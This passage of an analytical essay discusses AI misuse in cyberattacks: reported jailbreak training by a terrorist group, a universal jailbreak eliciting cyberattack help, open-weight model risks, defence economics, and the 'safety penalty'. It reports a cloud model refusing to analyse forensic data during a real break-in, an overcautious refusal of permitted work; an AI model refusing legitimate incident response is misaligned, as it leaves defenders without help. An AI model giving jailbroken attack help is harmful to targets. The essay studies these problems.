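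Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two reasons for urgency. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons and attack planning. If true, this would be direct evidence that the techniques spread through teaching, though it does not show how much the training achieves. They also report that somebody has found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that elicits help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's tests had found none, so a clean result on that leaderboard does not rule one out.

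### When the attacker has downloaded the model

The developer of an open-weight model has its best chance to act before publication, when it can still withhold the weights or test the model with its refusals removed.

Companies that host open models or rent out computing power could still screen requests and close accounts, which would matter most for models too large to run at home. Techzine argues that a ban on hosting unchecked models would become an endless pursuit of new copies and providers. That seems right for determined users, who need only one provider outside the rules, but screening could still inconvenience casual users.

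Protecting likely targets works whichever model an attacker uses. In the 2026 intrusion cases, attackers mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, so organisations can make progress by installing software updates quickly, strengthening login checks and limiting what each account can access. Hospitals and small firms that can't do this alone need help.

Hardening can also make attacks unprofitable. In the earlier example, an attack that cost $40 and had a 5 per cent chance of bringing in $1,000 was worthwhile. If better defences reduce the chance to 3 per cent, the attack brings in $30 on average, less than it costs. If the cost then falls to $10, the attack becomes profitable again, so the defences have to keep improving as models get cheaper. This calculation does not apply to a hacktivist or terrorist who doesn't need to make a profit.

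### What refusals cost defenders

Safeguards can also hinder the people protecting those targets, a problem Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response.

A safeguard could easily make this mistake, because forensic records often contain an attacker's commands and malicious code. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so by that standard such a refusal is a false alarm. It is also particularly harmful, because a security team in the middle of a break-in may be losing data, whereas a programmer can usually rephrase a request or wait until the next day.

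Talos argues that attackers have the advantage because they can use unrestricted models while defenders face refusals. Its own study of attackers' logs only partly supports this, since many attackers used the same commercial models and some met refusals. One could no longer maintain an attack tool as a result. Talos does not say how long the refusal delayed Hugging Face or how often other defenders have this problem. Still, attackers can usually choose when to begin and which model to use, while defenders have to respond with whatever tools they have ready.

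Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and keep a fallback, such as an unrestricted model on their own computers. A fallback would also have protected them when every customer lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June. But a local model needs suitable hardware, may be months behind the best closed models, and could help an intruder who gets control of it. Verified access would let defenders use a stronger model if the developer approves them in time, but a hospital that applies after a break-in has started will probably get its answer too late.
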